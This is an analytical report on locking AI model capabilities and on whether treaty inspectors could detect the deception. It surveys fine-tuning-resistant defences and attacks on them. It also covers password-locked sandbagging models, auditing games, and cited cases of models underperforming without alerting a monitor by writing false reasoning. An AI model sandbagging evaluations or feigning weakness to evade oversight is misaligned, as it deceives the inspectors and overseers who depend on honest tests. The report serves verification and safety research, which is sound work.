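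They also offer two ways to measure the error on the restricted subject. One lowers the probability of the right answer, so it needs labelled examples. The other pushes the model to give every answer the same probability and needs only the pictures. The choice affects how narrow the protection is. With photographs of faces, the first could stop a model from learning to classify people by race but still let it learn to identify gender, while the second would block all face classification. A state that wanted to protect one hidden skill would presumably prefer the narrower version.

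The main test measured how well an image classifier protected with SOPHON resisted fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten categories. After 20 passes through the training pictures, the protected classifier scored 15.2%, compared with 84.8% for the unprotected classifier, 62.7% for a network trained from scratch, and 10% for guessing. The protection lowered the classifier's accuracy on its normal task only from 99.6% to 96.2%. Deng and colleagues also protected an image generator against learning to produce faces, and after 20 passes its error was still well above that of a generator trained from scratch.

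But in the later tests by Hong, Xiang and Liu, an attack with labelled examples left a SOPHON classifier better at classifying the excluded pictures than an ordinary model. Rehearsing attacks during training may protect a model only against similar attacks. An inspector can choose a method after the owner has finished training, so the owner has to prepare for every method the inspector might use.

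### How quickly language models relearn

Other researchers have used simulated tampering on language models. The best-known method is TAR, by Tamirisa and colleagues, which is meant to stop dangerous knowledge from returning after a developer removes it. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested TAR and nine other defences. Most of the tests used Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, after each method had been applied to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. They then fine-tuned the model and counted the steps until it scored above 60% on WMDP-bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on the subject.

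The table shows some of the results at three learning rates. ELM, RMU and RepNoise alter a finished model to remove or disrupt its knowledge. Deep Ignorance is a separate model whose developers filtered dangerous biology out of its training text from the start.

| Model | Score before fine-tuning | Steps at 0.000001 | Steps at 0.00001 | Steps at 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected Llama | 48.2% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
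| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | over 510 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | over 510 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0% | over 510 | 66 | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance | 40.8% | not tested | over 510 | 126 |

At the highest learning rate, all ten defences failed within about 126 steps. An inspector who tried only the lowest rate would have thought that TAR worked, because the model still scored 30.7% after 510 steps. At five times that rate, it passed 60% in about 126 steps. An inspector needs to try several learning rates before concluding that fine-tuning doesn't help, which takes little compute when each attempt is a few dozen steps.

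These results don't show that the models still had all the knowledge. Even the unprotected Llama started below 60%, so every model had to learn something new to reach the target. The Deep Ignorance model needed only about twice as many steps as TAR, even though its developers had tried to keep the dangerous material out altogether. As with the other locks, the inspector would need an honest model for comparison.

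### Training only a secret part of the model

Private Mask Pre-Training, by Wang and colleagues, builds in resistance to fine-tuning from the start by training a secret subset of 70% of the weights and leaving the rest at their random starting values.

To choose the 70%, the owner trains briefly and ranks every weight by how much changing it affects the model's error. Once the top 70% has stayed almost the same for several steps, the owner fixes the selection and begins the real training.

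The trained weights adapt to the particular random values around them, and fine-tuning the whole model disrupts this by changing both. When Wang and colleagues shifted only the selected weights slightly in a random direction, the model's error hardly changed, but it rose sharply when they shifted all the weights.

Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that a step of fine-tuning without the mask (the record of which weights were trained) tends to undo some of what the model learned. The proof is not very convincing, because it assumes that moving the untrained weights does harm. Nobody has optimised those weights, so moving them in the right direction could just as well help, and Wang and colleagues note that this part of their calculation could be positive or negative.

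The measured effect is moderate. One test was MNLI, which sets the same sentence-pair task that Zeng and Lu used. After full fine-tuning, an ordinary model with the TinyLlama design and 1.1 billion weights scored 71.2%, and the protected version scored 59.5%. Guessing would score about 33%, so the protected model still made roughly 70% of the ordinary model's gain over guessing. With adapters, the ordinary model scored 66.9% and the protected one scored 61.2%. Changing the learning rate or training for longer didn't close the gap.

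The mask lets the owner fine-tune only the selected weights. Fine-tuning with the mask gave better results than fine-tuning without it, with some of the largest gains on MNLI, but recovered only part of the lost performance. Unlike SOPHON, the method leaves the owner no untreated original, so a state that wanted a fully adaptable model for itself would have to train a second one.

The base models were also very weak. Before fine-tuning, the ordinary model scored 36.8% on MNLI and the protected one 32.8%, both close to guessing. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, object that such scores can't show whether the method damages a model's normal performance. The training run used only about 164 million tokens (20,000 updates of 32 passages with 256 tokens each), or one for every seven weights. El Feghali and colleagues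 used 2 billion tokens to teach Spanish to a model a sixth of the size. It is hard to guess whether the effect would persist in a properly trained model.

The mask may not stay secret either. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker can't find it from the gradients, which measure how strongly the error responds to each weight, because the gradient values for trained and untrained weights overlap. But their chart leaves out gradients close to zero, which they report belong mostly to untrained weights. An attacker would surely look there. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that the sizes of the weights could also reveal the mask.

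### Making ordinary training steps too large

Rosati and colleagues propose a defence called SpecDef, which takes seconds to apply and leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Suppose a simple model has two weights, both equal to 1, and multiplies its input by each in turn. The owner replaces the first weight with 1,000 and the second with 0.001. The output stays the same, but it is now much more sensitive to changes in the second weight. Adding 0.001 to that weight doubles the output, whereas in the original model it would have changed the output by 0.1%.

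Fine-tuning consists of many small changes like that one, so steps that suited the original model are far too large for the modified one and wreck it. The attacker has to take much smaller steps, and if the owner inflates the weight enough, those steps become too small to have a useful effect at the precision computers use for training.

In a real model, a layer's weights form a matrix that stretches signals more in some directions than in others, by amounts called its singular values. SpecDef picks a few layers, multiplies their largest singular values by a number α, and adds a compensating layer next to each that shrinks the signal by the same factor. Even with α at a billion, scores on standard tests changed by only about a point. Since SpecDef preserves the model's answer to every prompt, it should also leave a password lock intact.

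The theory depends on L, the sharpest curvature of the model's error. A steeply curved valley forces whoever is training the model to take short steps, or they will jump from one side to the other. For the best method that uses only the slope, the guaranteed number of steps to get within ε of the lowest error is about

k = √(2Ld² / ε) − 1

where d is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. If L becomes 10,000 times larger, this number becomes about 100 times larger. Rosati and colleagues prove that inflating a layer's singular values can raise L as far as the owner likes, provided that the neighbouring layers line up suitably.

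In their tests on Llama, with α at 10,000, fine-tuning on hazardous biology ruined the model within about 13 steps at every learning rate. They stopped each run once the model's perplexity had doubled. Training methods that estimate the curvature and adapt to it also failed when α was high enough. Like Henderson and colleagues, who wrote about "self-destructing models" in 2023, they count a ruined model as a success for the defence. That makes sense against a thief, but an inspector would be suspicious if training always ruined the model.

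With the multiplier α set to only 1,000, the defence didn't reliably stop a model with 20 billion weights from learning. Rosati and colleagues warn that a small α can even speed up fine-tuning.

### Why an informed attacker can undo it

Anyone who understands SpecDef can restore the original model by multiplying each inflated layer by its compensating layer. In the example with two weights, 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. Rosati and colleagues concede this and say an owner might be able to disguise the compensation better, but they didn't try because they had found an attack that also works on disguised versions.

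The attack replaces a layer that multiplies its input by a large factor with several layers that each multiply by a smaller one. For example, three layers that each multiply by 10 have the same effect as one layer that multiplies by 1,000, but they are much easier to train. In general, if a model has n layers and its largest singular value is M, the attacker can reduce that value to M^(1/k) by adding at most (k − 1) × n layers. If M is a billion and k is 4, the largest singular value falls to about 178.

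This worked in practice. After Rosati and colleagues inflated one layer of Llama by a factor of a billion, adding three layers let the model pass 60% on WMDP-bio in 30 steps. They also applied SpecDef to every layer of a model with 360 million weights. Undoing it required expanding the model to about four times its original size when α was 100,000, and about ten times when α was 10 million. So making the lock 100 times stronger in theory meant the attacker's model had to be only about two and a half times as large. At the highest setting, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

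Rosati and colleagues also prove, under fairly standard assumptions about how networks behave, that inflating weight matrices is the only way to increase the curvature without limit. Their attack therefore covers a whole class of defences, including ones nobody has invented yet. They conclude that such defences can deter attackers with little skill or money but would not stop a state. An inspectorate with a state's resources should also be able to undo them if it has the weights.

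### Blocking training on one subject

SpecDef and Private Mask Pre-Training interfere with training on every subject, so an inspector could notice the interference by trying to teach the model something harmless. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to block only harmful training. During fine-tuning, a correction passes backwards from the model's answer through its earlier layers and determines how their weights change. Huang and colleagues insert a layer near the end of the model that stops this correction when the training example is harmful.

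For an internal signal h, which is a row of numbers, the inserted layer computes

O(h) = (h W hᵀ) h

where W is a fixed matrix and hᵀ is h written as a column. The part in brackets comes out as a single number, so the layer only rescales the signal. A second inserted part, the inverse adapter, scales it back to normal. Suppose signals have two numbers and W keeps only the second. For h = (3, 4), the bracket equals 4 × 4 = 16, the layer outputs (48, 64), and the adapter divides by 16 to recover (3, 4).

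The owner chooses W so that hW is zero for the signals that harmful requests produce, such as (5, 0) in this example. Every term in the formula for the layer's correction contains hW or its mirror image, so the correction is also zero.

This has a problem in its pure form. If the bracket is exactly zero, the layer erases the signal and the adapter has nothing to restore. If the bracket is small but not zero, the adapter undoes the layer's effect on both the signal and the correction, because an operation followed by its exact inverse changes nothing. The working version relies on a gate, which blocks the correction when a measure of hW falls below a threshold that the owner has set using harmful examples.

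In six combinations of models and data, fine-tuning on harmful examples left the models about as safe as they had been at release. But Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker has one GPU and about 100 harmful examples, and can't delete, bypass or replace the inserted part, which the owner would protect by some other means, such as encryption. An inspector with the complete, readable model could remove the layer and its adapter without changing the model's outputs. The owner could undo the protection just as easily.

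The method could cause more trouble if the inspector had to fine-tune the model through the owner's service, because the inspector could supply training examples but could not remove the gate. Fine-tuning would work normally on harmless subjects but achieve little on the restricted one, as an inspector might expect from a model with no ability in that subject.

### Making training expensive

With DLR-Lock, there is no extra layer to remove. Sakamoto and colleagues assume that the attacker knows exactly how the lock works and has all the weights. They measure its strength by the locking factor, κ, which is how many times more it costs to adapt the locked model than the original:

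cost of adapting the locked model ≥ κ × cost of adapting the original

Both figures are the GPU-hours the attacker needs to reach the same performance on the same task, using the least compute-intensive method the attacker could actually carry out. They include any trial runs needed to find good settings.

Sakamoto and colleagues doubt that an owner can create a strong lock just by training for it, since the owner would be using gradient descent to find weights on which gradient descent fails. They tried this on a small network with 29 penalty strengths, and no run produced weights that were much harder to train and still did the same job. Rescaling of the kind SpecDef uses does produce such weights, but an informed attacker can reverse it.

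DLR-Lock instead exploits a difference between running a model and training it. A computer running a model can discard each intermediate value once the next layer has used it. During training, it has to keep those values or recalculate them, because it needs them to work out how to change each layer.

The owner replaces each MLP block with a long chain of thin layers that gives nearly the same output. In the smallest model tested, a 0.6-billion-weight version of Qwen3, each MLP has about 9.4 million weights, and its replacement has 141 layers of about 67,000 weights each. The total hardly changes, so running the model takes about as much arithmetic as before, but training has to store the intermediate values of 141 layers instead of one. The memory needed for this grows roughly in proportion to the width of the signal divided by the width of the thin layers, which here is 1,024 / 32 = 32.

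To build the chains, the owner first trains each one to copy its MLP, then trains all of them together so that the whole model's predictions match the original's. Long chains are slower to run than a single block, even with software written specially for them. A locked model with 8 billion weights took 22% longer to process very long texts and more than twice as long for short ones.

### What an inspector's budget would buy

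Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest locked model and its original on Wikipedia articles. The original matched the locked model's best result with 4.8 times less text. The locked model also had to recalculate intermediate values to fit into memory, which raised the computation for each token by a third. Reaching that result therefore took the locked model 4.8 × 4/3 = 6.4 times as much computation as the original. For a model with 1.7 billion weights, the ratio was 10 × 4/3 = 13.3.

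Running time differed much more, by a factor of 109 for the smaller model and 189 for the larger one. Sakamoto and colleagues say that the 109-fold figure overstates the extra time an attacker would need, because it includes delays that better software could remove. The real figure probably lies between 109 and the smaller difference given earlier.

Suppose an inspector has 1,000 GPU-hours to fine-tune a locked model. The table shows how much fine-tuning of the unlocked model would achieve the same result.

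| Model size | Basis | Locking factor | What 1,000 GPU-hours are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | Computation | 6.4 | 156 hours |
| 0.6 billion weights | Running time | 109 | 9 hours |
| 1.7 billion weights | Computation | 13.3 | 75 hours |
| 1.7 billion weights | Running time | 189 | 5 hours |

A 6.4-fold increase in compute would be a nuisance for an inspectorate with a government's budget, but the inspectorate could afford 6,400 GPU-hours for work that should have taken 1,000. A 109-fold increase might make thorough testing impractical, especially if the inspectorate had many models to examine.

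Spending more money may not be enough, though, because the locked model in these tests never reached the original's best result at any of the four learning rates. The factors apply only up to the locked model's best performance, and an inspector usually wants to know the most a model can do. The gap also remained when Sakamoto and colleagues limited the training text to 1 million or 5 million tokens and repeated it, which is closer to the situation of an inspector who has a small set of expert demonstrations.

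On the other hand, the factors come from one kind of attack, and a more efficient one would lower them. Sakamoto and colleagues also considered freezing the chains, using adapters and turning the chains back into ordinary MLPs, and report that none of these made adaptation efficient. The method was published only in 2026, and its designers ran the attacks themselves.

DLR-Lock also makes the model worse, and more so at larger sizes. The model with 8 billion weights fell from 73.0% to 58.1% on the MMLU exam. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute this drop partly to too little training for a model of that size, and expect more training to narrow it. The drop is a serious drawback for a company that wants people to use its model, but a state that wanted its model to look weak might not mind, since it could keep the original for itself.

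### Converting the model back

The most promising attack for an inspector is to run the owner's procedure in reverse, training ordinary MLPs to copy the chains. Sakamoto and colleagues found that this costs about as much as applying the lock. They consider that expensive because they assume an attacker who wants to save money. But an inspector would pay it only once, and could then fine-tune the converted model at the normal cost as often as necessary.

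Locking the smallest model took about 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. A modern data-centre chip running efficiently can do hundreds of trillions of operations a second, so one chip might lock the model in a few hours or days. Locking a frontier model would take much more computation, but should still take far less than training one.

Sakamoto and colleagues exclude attackers with the resources to train or distil an equivalent model themselves, since no lock can stop them. Training a new model from scratch would not help an inspector, who needs to know what the owner's model can do. Converting the submitted model is more useful, but it works best with text similar to the owner's training data, which the inspector may not have.

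If the model also has a password lock, conversion could fail in a less obvious way. The new MLPs learn to copy the chains only on the text the inspector uses, which wouldn't contain the password. The signals that bring out the hidden skill might therefore never appear, and the converted model might not inherit it. The inspector would then have a model that was easy to fine-tune but lacked the skill they were looking for. The owner faces the same problem when applying DLR-Lock to a password-locked model, but can include the password in the training text.

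## What would a state gain by submitting a locked model, and what would it have to achieve?

A state that passed off a strong model as a weak one would keep its capability while its rivals held back. No case of a state doing this with a locked model is publicly known, and no published study has tested the whole deception. There are no treaty inspections of AI models yet, and War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, an essay on lessons from arms control, treats even a limited US–China monitoring agreement as hypothetical. Any account of how the deception would work is therefore an inference from experiments run for other purposes.

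A state's gain from submitting a locked model depends on what the agreement limits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions two possible rules, a cap on the number of operations used to train a model and a cap on its score in a test of dangerous skills. A lock helps only against the cap on scores, because a training run that uses too many operations breaks the agreement however badly the model performs afterwards.

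RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses game theory to study a race between states towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which each state can comply, race openly or cheat in secret. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but deterring a state that cheats to reach AGI first requires detection. A convincingly weak test result would make detection less likely.

### Simpler ways to cheat

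A state could avoid the work of building a lock by submitting a different model. It could submit an older or smaller one and run the strong one elsewhere. It could submit a copy saved before the last stage of training, when the model had not yet learned to break into networks. Or it could put that skill in an adapter and withhold the adapter. El Feghali and colleagues describe two systems, AdapterSwap and FlexOlmo, that already keep knowledge in separate parts which an operator can load or leave out. They object that withholding weights defeats the purpose of an open release, but that wouldn't matter to a state trying to deceive inspectors.

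An owner who runs the model and only lets the inspector send it questions could hide its capabilities with even less effort. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that humans could instruct models to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities. This deception is easy to undo once the inspector can train the model. The Decoder reports that in experiments by Ryd and colleagues, fine-tuning on ten verified answers restored 83% to 99% of the performance of a model that had been told to underperform.

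Handing over a weaker model instead of a locked one also removes the risk that an inspector will unlock the hidden skill, because the weaker model doesn't contain it. The inspector could only teach the model that skill. A state would presumably substitute a weaker model wherever it could do so undetected.

### Tying the tested model to the real one

A lock therefore seems worth building only if inspectors can tell whether the model they tested is the one the state trained or uses. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat being able to tell this as a basic condition of any useful evaluation. They note that developers often give customers a different version of a model from the one outside evaluators test.

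The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests hashing software at inspection so that later tampering can be detected. Scher and Thiergart propose hashing the model's code and weights together inside a protected area of the chip, which then signs the result. Inspectors could compare the hash of the model they evaluated with the hash of the model in everyday use. They could also re-run parts of the training and check that this produces the same weights.

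Researchers have tried related methods on commercial services. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that records a provider's work in blocks and recalculates a sample of them. In two of the paper's set-ups, both using a model with 8 billion weights, the checks caught a substituted model 79.6% and 98.0% of the time. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator commits to a record of the model's internal signals, and an honest record from a substitute reveals the substitution.

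Inspectors might, though, check only a hash of the weights. The table shows which frauds would get past that check and some weaker and stronger checks. The entries are inferences that assume each lock performs as its designers described and the checking hardware is sound. In the table, "Works" means the check alone would not expose the fraud.

| What inspectors check | Weaker or earlier model | Withheld adapter | Tiered model | Key in the chip | Password |
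|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results only | Works | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Hash of the weights, once | Works if the owner swaps models later | Works | Works if the owner applies the key later | Works | Works |
| Hash of the weights, throughout use | Fails | Works | Fails | Works | Works |
| Hash of weights and code, throughout use | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |

A single check proves little, because the owner can change the model afterwards. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns of attackers who alter a model's weights in memory after the initial check. Even if inspectors hashed the weights constantly, the owner wouldn't need a lock, because an adapter can change the model's behavior without altering the original weights.

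A lock has a clear advantage over simpler frauds only if inspectors make sure that the weights and code stay the same for as long as the model runs, and using the key doesn't alter either one. A password alters neither, but a plain password lock is the type inspectors would be most likely to open by fine-tuning. Tiered models have resisted fine-tuning better in the few tests so far, but applying the key rearranges their weights and changes the hash.

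Few states could demand such strict checks today. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would be one to four years before inspectors could prove that the same model was trained, evaluated and used. They were unsure whether existing chips could be made secure against a determined state.

A state with secret computers could do without a lock by submitting an honest weak model and training a strong one that it never declares. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that as violations need less computing capacity, finding hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to become intractable. The verification methods that Baker and colleagues describe are for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Fine-tuning takes far less, so a state that could copy its declared model out of a monitored data centre might add the forbidden skill on a small hidden cluster. Locks would therefore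 appeal mainly to a state that expects inspectors to know about nearly all its hardware.

### What the owner would need

To fool inspectors who had established which model they were testing, a state would need the model to look believably weak and to fit the training effort the state had declared. The lock would have to keep the model weak under elicitation, restore its full capability when the key was used, and remain undetected.

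The best evidence on whether a locked model can convincingly appear weak comes from a game organised by the UK AI Security Institute with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team produced five versions of a language model, two of which had password locks. The password had to raise a locked model's score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test. A blue team had 160 person-hours to question the models and study their internal signals to work out which were underperforming. It identified one locked model, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three unlocked models.

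The blue team then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and judged two correctly. Models that imitated the answers of a real weaker model were harder to catch than models trained to follow an instruction to do badly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes this as representative of "a malicious developer seeking to fool evaluators", so it is the closest published study to the treaty scenario.

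But it is only a partial match, because the blue team had no declared training run to compare with the results and had days of work rather than a government's resources. The red team also gave the honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. An honest state would want its model to look as ordinary as possible, so inspectors might make fewer false accusations.

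A locked model's scores would have to be plausible for the amount of training the state declared. If a state reports an enormous training run and submits a model that does badly at everything, inspectors will want to know where the computation went. A lock on one skill leaves less to explain, because the model's other scores can match its training. The computation used to create the lock might also be hard to spot. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who declares 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because the chips repeated some calculations to save memory. If inspectors have to accept discrepancies that large, the 5% of extra pretraining that a tiered model can need would fall well within them.

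The training data are a bigger problem for the owner. Any truthful record of the training would include the thousands of deliberately poor answers used to build a password lock. According to Baker and colleagues, detecting data and code designed to fool a partial re-run is an open research problem.

The key must also work on the exact file that inspectors tested. A company that uses SOPHON or DLR-Lock can keep an untreated copy, but a state could not use such a copy if every model it runs must match the tested one.

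There may also be evidence outside the model. People have to build the lock, and supply the key whenever the state wants the full skill. Baker and colleagues say that how well whistleblower programmes work depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. Rival intelligence agencies might also notice the strong model being used. Scher and Thiergart think detecting such use is fairly easy for some economic and military applications but may be difficult for cyber operations and AI development. That difficulty would help a state hide the skills that an agreement on network intrusion restricts.

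### How the published locks compare

The table shows how well the main families of locks meet these needs. The judgements are inferences from the published experiments, and "untested" means those experiments don't cover the point.

| Family | Believably weak | Fits declared training | Survives elicitation | Full skill with the key | No visible trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered weights or signals (Deep-Lock, AdaLoc, SpanKey) | No, usually close to guessing | Untested | Mixed; SpanKey failed against 50 labelled pictures | Yes, or nearly | No for AdaLoc and SpanKey |
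| Key in a chip (LLA) | No, unusable | Untested | Mostly, against two-hour attacks | Yes, but untested on a real chip | Untested |
| Plain password | Partly; the blue team caught one of two before training them | Untested | No, one good answer is often enough | Yes, or nearly | Mixed; some signs in internal signals |
| Password with circuit-breaking | Untested on suspicious testers | Untested | Largely against fine-tuning, but not against similar passwords | Within four points | Untested |
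| Tiered models | Plausible, in very small models | Untested | Yes for invented facts, untested for skills | Yes, for the small tasks tried | No, a partial trace in the weights |
| Non-transferable learning | No, close to guessing | Untested | No, attacks broke all five methods in one survey | Nearly, in the text version with keys | No, repeated answers |
| Resistance to fine-tuning (Private Mask Pre-Training, SpecDef, DLR-Lock) | Hides nothing by itself | Untested | Raises the cost of training | Varies from none to full | No for SpecDef and DLR-Lock |

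None of the families meets every need. The column on declared training reads "untested" throughout because none of these experiments compared a locked model's scores with a training effort declared by its owner. Most designers had thieves and unauthorised users in mind. The studies of password locks did consider auditors, but those auditors had no such declaration to check. Nobody has shown that a state could combine a lock that looks believable with one that resists fine-tuning and keep the strengths of both.

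The experiments also hid fairly harmless things. El Feghali and colleagues used stand-ins for sensitive capabilities because their models were too small to have any worth testing. Several entries could look better or worse for a frontier model hiding skill at network intrusion.

### When the owner is a state

Commercial designers accept much weaker locks to keep their models useful. Sakamoto and colleagues define a lock so that the locked model's error must stay within a small margin of the original's on every task. Wang and colleagues set the same requirement for Private Mask Pre-Training, and also assume that the trainer can't predict what an unauthorised user will want to teach the model. A state hiding one skill knows that an inspector will try to teach the model that skill, so it could use the targeted methods that Wang and colleagues consider unrealistic for a company.

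The state could also tolerate more damage to the model, such as the drop in exam scores that DLR-Lock caused. But if inspectors have confirmed that the submitted model is the one in use, the state has to do its own work with that model, so the key must undo any damage that would hinder that work.

A company can announce its lock, and doing so may even discourage thieves. El Feghali and colleagues distinguish their work from TrojanNet because they want legitimate access control, not a covert way to distribute a model. They can accept a trace in the weights as long as it doesn't reveal the key. For a deceptive state, the trace could be enough to ruin the plan, because an inspector who finds good evidence of a lock can ask for the key without knowing what the lock hides. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation.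 In this respect, the inspector has an easier task than a thief, who still has to get the model working.

An inspecting state may also have more money than a thief. Sakamoto and colleagues leave out attackers who can afford to pretrain or distil a comparable model. Someone stealing a company's model probably can't, but another major AI power could. Several states could also share the cost of unlocking a model, since Sakamoto and colleagues note that attackers who cooperate need to recover an unlocked model only once. A small state inspecting a much richer one would be in much the same position as a thief, or a worse one if it had no experts to demonstrate the skill.

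Even with a large budget, inspectors may not get enough time or access, because the owner may allow only a short visit or insist that the model stay on the owner's machines. The owner can also spend more. Sakamoto and colleagues' definition sets no limit on the cost of locking, because a company pays it once and spreads it over all its users. A state could spend heavily on a single model if it thought the hidden skill was valuable enough.

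### Why distillation doesn't recover a hidden skill

The comparison between a thief and an inspector fails for distillation. Sakamoto and colleagues treat distillation as a way around any lock because it needs only the locked model's outputs. It does work against DLR-Lock, which makes a model hard to retrain but does not hide its abilities. A copy trained on the model's outputs can learn the same abilities without the structure that makes retraining hard.

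A lock that hides a skill is different, because the skill is missing from the outputs. If g is the locked model and s is the copy, distillation adjusts s to minimise

L = average difference between s(x) and g(x)

over the inputs x that the inspector tries. If the locked model completes six intrusion tasks out of a hundred without its key, a perfect copy also completes about six. More questions and more computing power make the copy more accurate, but they only make it a more accurate copy of the weak behaviour.

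This is an inference from how distillation works, and it assumes that none of the inspector's inputs happens to act as the key. A thief can sometimes avoid the problem by paying for the owner's unlocked service and copying that. The inspector has no unlocked service to query, and so has to work on the submitted model itself.

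## How could an inspector detect a lock or recover what it hides?

Researchers have several ways to test for hidden capabilities. Most work well on models told to underperform, and less well on models trained to do so. Fine-tuning on good answers has been one of the most effective methods, but it also improves models without a lock, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model has one. None of the published tests sets a firm upper bound on what a model can do.

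An inspector's chances depend on how much access the owner gives. The table shows what each level adds to the one above it. The entries are inferred from published attacks, many of them on small models.

| Access | Locks the inspector might notice | Locks the inspector might open | What a low score would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Those that leave the model broken, repetitive or refusing | Some password locks, by guessing a similar string; some non-transferable models, by disguising the input | Only a lower bound |
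| Weights, without training | AdaLoc, SpanKey, SpecDef and DLR-Lock, from their structure; perhaps tiered models | SpecDef; some password locks, by changing internal signals | Still a lower bound, but usually a better one |
| Weights, with fine-tuning | Plain password locks, from a sudden improvement | Many plain password locks; SpanKey; non-transferable models | That the methods tried bring out no more |
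| Training records as well | Any lock whose data or code the records include | Any lock whose key the records include | Something close to an upper bound, if the records are complete |

### Testing outputs alone

A model that can answer correctly but deliberately avoids the right answers should score lower than one that guesses. On 100 questions with four choices each, guessing gives about 25 right answers, and a score of 10 would be very unlikely by luck. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this check on models with 7 to 9 billion weights that had instructions to underperform, and the check caught none of them. The models favoured certain positions in the list of choices instead of avoiding the right answers. One Llama model picked option E 21 percentage points more often than usual. Counting how often it chose each position would have exposed it, but a lock that copies a real weaker model's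 answers should produce neither a below-chance score nor an unusual preference for certain positions.

An inspector can also look at which questions a model gets wrong. A weak model should mostly fail the hard ones, so a model that solves hard problems and fails easy ones looks suspicious. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tests for such patterns, using a threshold set to falsely flag 10% of honest runs. The test caught at least 90% of runs in which a model was told to underperform selectively, but only 35% of those in which it underperformed at everything.

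To catch a general drop, the same study compared the model's ability on 40 questions with its ability in earlier tests. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of runs. But an inspector would rarely have those earlier scores, because a deceptive owner wouldn't have let anyone test the unlocked model. And a model locked to imitate a real weaker model should fail questions in a natural pattern.

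A 10% false-alarm rate can also mean that most flagged models are honest when locks are rare. Suppose inspectors examine 200 models, 10 of which have locks, with a test that catches 95% of locks and flags 10% of honest models. They would flag nine or ten locked models and about 19 honest ones, so about two thirds of their accusations would be wrong.

An inspector who reads a model's written reasoning can also miss concealment. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites experiments in which frontier models, by writing false reasoning, underperformed without alerting a monitor 16% to 36% of the time.

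### A blind exercise with five models

The UK AI Security Institute's exercise is a tougher test of these methods because the blue team didn't know which of the five models had locks. One of the locked models, Cedar, was a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. Without its password, it imitated a Llama model with 8 billion weights on most tasks. The other, Oak, came from the same 70-billion-weight model but underperformed only on computer-hacking challenges, which makes it more like a model in which a state has hidden one forbidden skill.

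At first, the blue team could not train the models. It read transcripts, tried many prompts and examined internal signals. It found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers and concluded that Cedar was the only one of the five fit for release.

Prompting misled the team because honest models often improved as much as locked ones, even when the prompts were irrelevant. It did help the team identify Oak, whose score on the hacking challenges rose by 8 percentage points.

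One of the three honest models that the blue team wrongly flagged, Yew, was a copy of the small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected more from a model of that size and put the chance that it was underperforming at 95%. An automated transcript reader judged another honest model, Baobab, suspicious, partly because its score of 49.9% was so close to half. The team made no false accusations in an earlier practice round, in which the honest models had no odd habits. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* gives no general detection rate, because it had only ten models and one blue team across both rounds.

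Asking the models directly didn't help either. *Did you lie?* (2026) shows that confessions can be unreliable. It put 11 questions about underperformance to ordinary models, and Llama 3.3 falsely answered yes to three. The model claimed to imitate a weaker AI in evaluations and to underperform on hacking challenges when it had tools. Cedar and Oak, which the red team built from Llama 3.3, really did these things. An inspector couldn't have distinguished a confession from either of them from the original model's false ones. The smaller Llama model gave six false confessions, while three models from other families gave none.

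### Looking for oddities in the weights

An inspector with the complete file can look for parts that an ordinary model wouldn't have, such as AdaLoc's zeroed weights, DLR-Lock's chains of thin layers or SpecDef's compensating layers. A tiered model may have unusually small weights in the parts its key moves, but picking the smallest parts was right only about 54% of the time in the best published test.

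Models that hide nothing can look odd too, because developers set weights to zero to make models cheaper to run and often try new architectures. Yew's useless layers were the kind of thing an inspector would look for, but they hid nothing. An unexplained part is a good reason to question the owner, and removing it may show whether it matters. But a password lock needs no special parts. Signs of extra training don't distinguish a locked model either, because developers fine-tune nearly every model they release.

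An inspector can also study the model's internal signals as it works. The blue team used probes, which are simple formulas trained on these signals to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. Cedar's probe scores were clearly higher than the small Llama model's on many tasks. But the probes also reacted to harmless habits, such as Baobab's double negatives, and they didn't work on Oak. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on their correct warning about Cedar.

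The rules of the exercise also barred the red team from training its models to fool such probes. A state would face no such restriction, so even the success with Cedar may overstate how well probes would work against one.

### Adding noise to the weights

Adding small random numbers to a model's weights normally makes it worse. If the model is holding back, though, the noise may disrupt whatever makes it withhold answers before it ruins the skill itself. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, turned this into a test. They made five sets of random numbers and added each at 100 strengths, which gave about 500 altered versions of a model. They then calculated

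φ = best score with noise / score without noise

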